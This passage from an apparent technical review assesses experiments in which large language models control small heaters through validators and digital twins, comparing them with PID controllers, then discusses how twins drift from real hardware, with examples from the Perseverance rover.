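The second test used real equipment, two small heaters on separate circuit boards, with a fan blowing on one of them. The model had to keep their average temperature at a target by choosing a power between 0 and 0.3 watts for each heater. One validator checked whether a proposal would bring the average closer to the target, and another checked the power limits. After a fixed number of rounds the system applied the best proposal it had, so an action could reach the heaters without passing both checks.

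Vyas and Mercangöz compared the model with a *PID controller*, the standard method for such tasks. It calculates the power u from the error e, the difference between the target and the measured temperature:

```
u = Kp × e  +  Ki × ∫ e dt  +  Kd × de/dt
```

The three terms respond to the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. An engineer chooses the constants Kp, Ki and Kd in advance.

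Because results on the real heaters were hard to repeat, the researchers also built a simulation of them, which they call a digital twin, and ran the controllers on that. The average errors, in degrees, were:

| Controller | Real heaters | Simulated heaters |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | – | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o-mini | – | 1.29 |
| Llama 3.2 | – | 1.88 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | – | 2.12 |

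GPT-3.5's error was 35% larger than the PID controller's on the real heaters and nearly three times as large in simulation. Vyas and Mercangöz call the two controllers' performance similar, which is fair for the real heaters but not for the simulation. All the models are old. The results give one figure per setting and no spread between runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

The simulated runs also cannot show what happens when a twin is wrong, because in those runs the simulation was the plant.

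### Temperatures that change while the model works

GPT-3.5's slow responses caused a problem on the real heaters that did not arise in simulation. The system took 34.2 seconds on average, and up to 73 seconds, to decide on an action, compared with an average of 12.5 seconds with the simulated heaters. The researchers paused the simulated heaters while the model worked, but the real heaters kept running on the previous command, so the temperatures used for a proposal were out of date by the time it was ready. According to Vyas and Mercangöz, this mismatch led to more rejected proposals, which made the next decision even slower.

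The heater values in the model's instructions make it possible to estimate the size of the effect. With T as the temperature in kelvin, P as the power in watts and the surroundings at 293.15 K, one heater follows:

```
2 × dT/dt = P − 0.012 × (T − 293.15) − 6.12×10⁻¹¹ × (T⁴ − 293.15⁴)
```

The second term on the right is heat lost to the air, and the third is heat lost by radiation. At 305.6 K the two losses add up to about 0.23 watts. If the heater is off at that point, it cools by about 3.4 degrees in 34 seconds, so a decision based on the earlier reading would use a temperature that is much too high.

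The language models also made mistakes when they calculated temperatures themselves. In one published comparison, the correct temperature rise between 3 and 30 seconds was 0.53 degrees, but the model predicted 3.74 degrees. About 0.28 watts would produce the predicted rise if no heat escaped, but heat losses at that temperature leave only about 0.05 watts to warm the heater. If the target had been 308 K, the model would have predicted an overshoot and reduced the power while the heater was still nearly two degrees too cold. This calculation, like that of the initial pressures in the carbon-storage system, is better left to ordinary code.

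### Correct switching, wrong temperature

In an earlier experiment, the same researchers, Vyas and Mercangöz, gave the model the simpler task of turning a heater off above 27 °C and on below 25 °C for 40 minutes. They presented the work at the process-control conference DYCOPS in 2025, in *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models*. Their design again includes a digital twin, but they did not build a separate one for this trial. Their validator checked each command against the switching rule.

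| Model | Correct command at first | Correct after revision | Time outside 25–27 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60.0% | 85.3% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.5% | 90.0% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 99.8% | 49% |
| GPT-4 | 93.8% | 96.1% | 56% |

GPT-4o followed the rule almost perfectly, but the temperature was out of range nearly half the time. A heater that switches off at 27 °C still holds heat, so the temperature keeps rising. Vyas and Mercangöz attribute GPT-4's poor result to its slow responses, about one decision every 19 seconds. Speed cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o was the fastest of the four models but kept the temperature in range for less time than GPT-3.5.

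### When the equipment no longer matches its twin

A twin that was correct when it was built can also become wrong later. Suppose a fan pointed at a heater triples the rate at which it loses heat to the air, but nobody updates the twin. The heater is at 305.6 K, and the model proposes the maximum power of 0.3 watts to warm it. Using the equation above, the twin predicts a rise of 0.9 degrees over the next 30 seconds, so the action passes the check. But the real heater now loses more than 0.5 watts, so it cools by about 2.5 degrees.

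The next sensor reading corrects the temperature in the twin but leaves its heat-loss value unchanged. The twin will therefore approve the same action again, although no permitted power can hold that temperature. An engineer could find the problem by noticing that the predictions are always warmer than the readings. A PID controller also cannot exceed the power limit, but it has no heat-loss value to update.

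Perseverance's equipment has also changed, and some of it never behaved as engineers expected. When JPL tested whether the rover could drive 100 kilometres rather than the 20 it was designed for, it found that the wheel brakes were operating much more often than engineers had modelled. The team has since changed how each day's driving starts to reduce wear. A digital twin built on the original assumption would be incomplete, like the trapped-ion laboratory's device models, and would miss the extra wear however carefully someone checked the commands.

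The rover also has a fast processor that can locate the rover by matching camera images to an orbital map. The processor's memory is not protected against radiation, and parts of it have become unreliable. Maimone and colleagues found at least 46 bits that can change from 1 to 0 within seconds, more often when the processor is warm. A simulation of the processor as originally built would give the same correct answer every time. The engineers noticed the fault because the real processor, when it repeated calculations on identical data, gave slightly different positions, less than a millimetre apart.

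They now keep the program away from the known bad memory and run each calculation more than once. The rover accepts a position only if two results agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. In the method's first full use on Mars, in February 2026, one attempt failed with a memory error, the next two gave identical positions, and the rover accepted the result.
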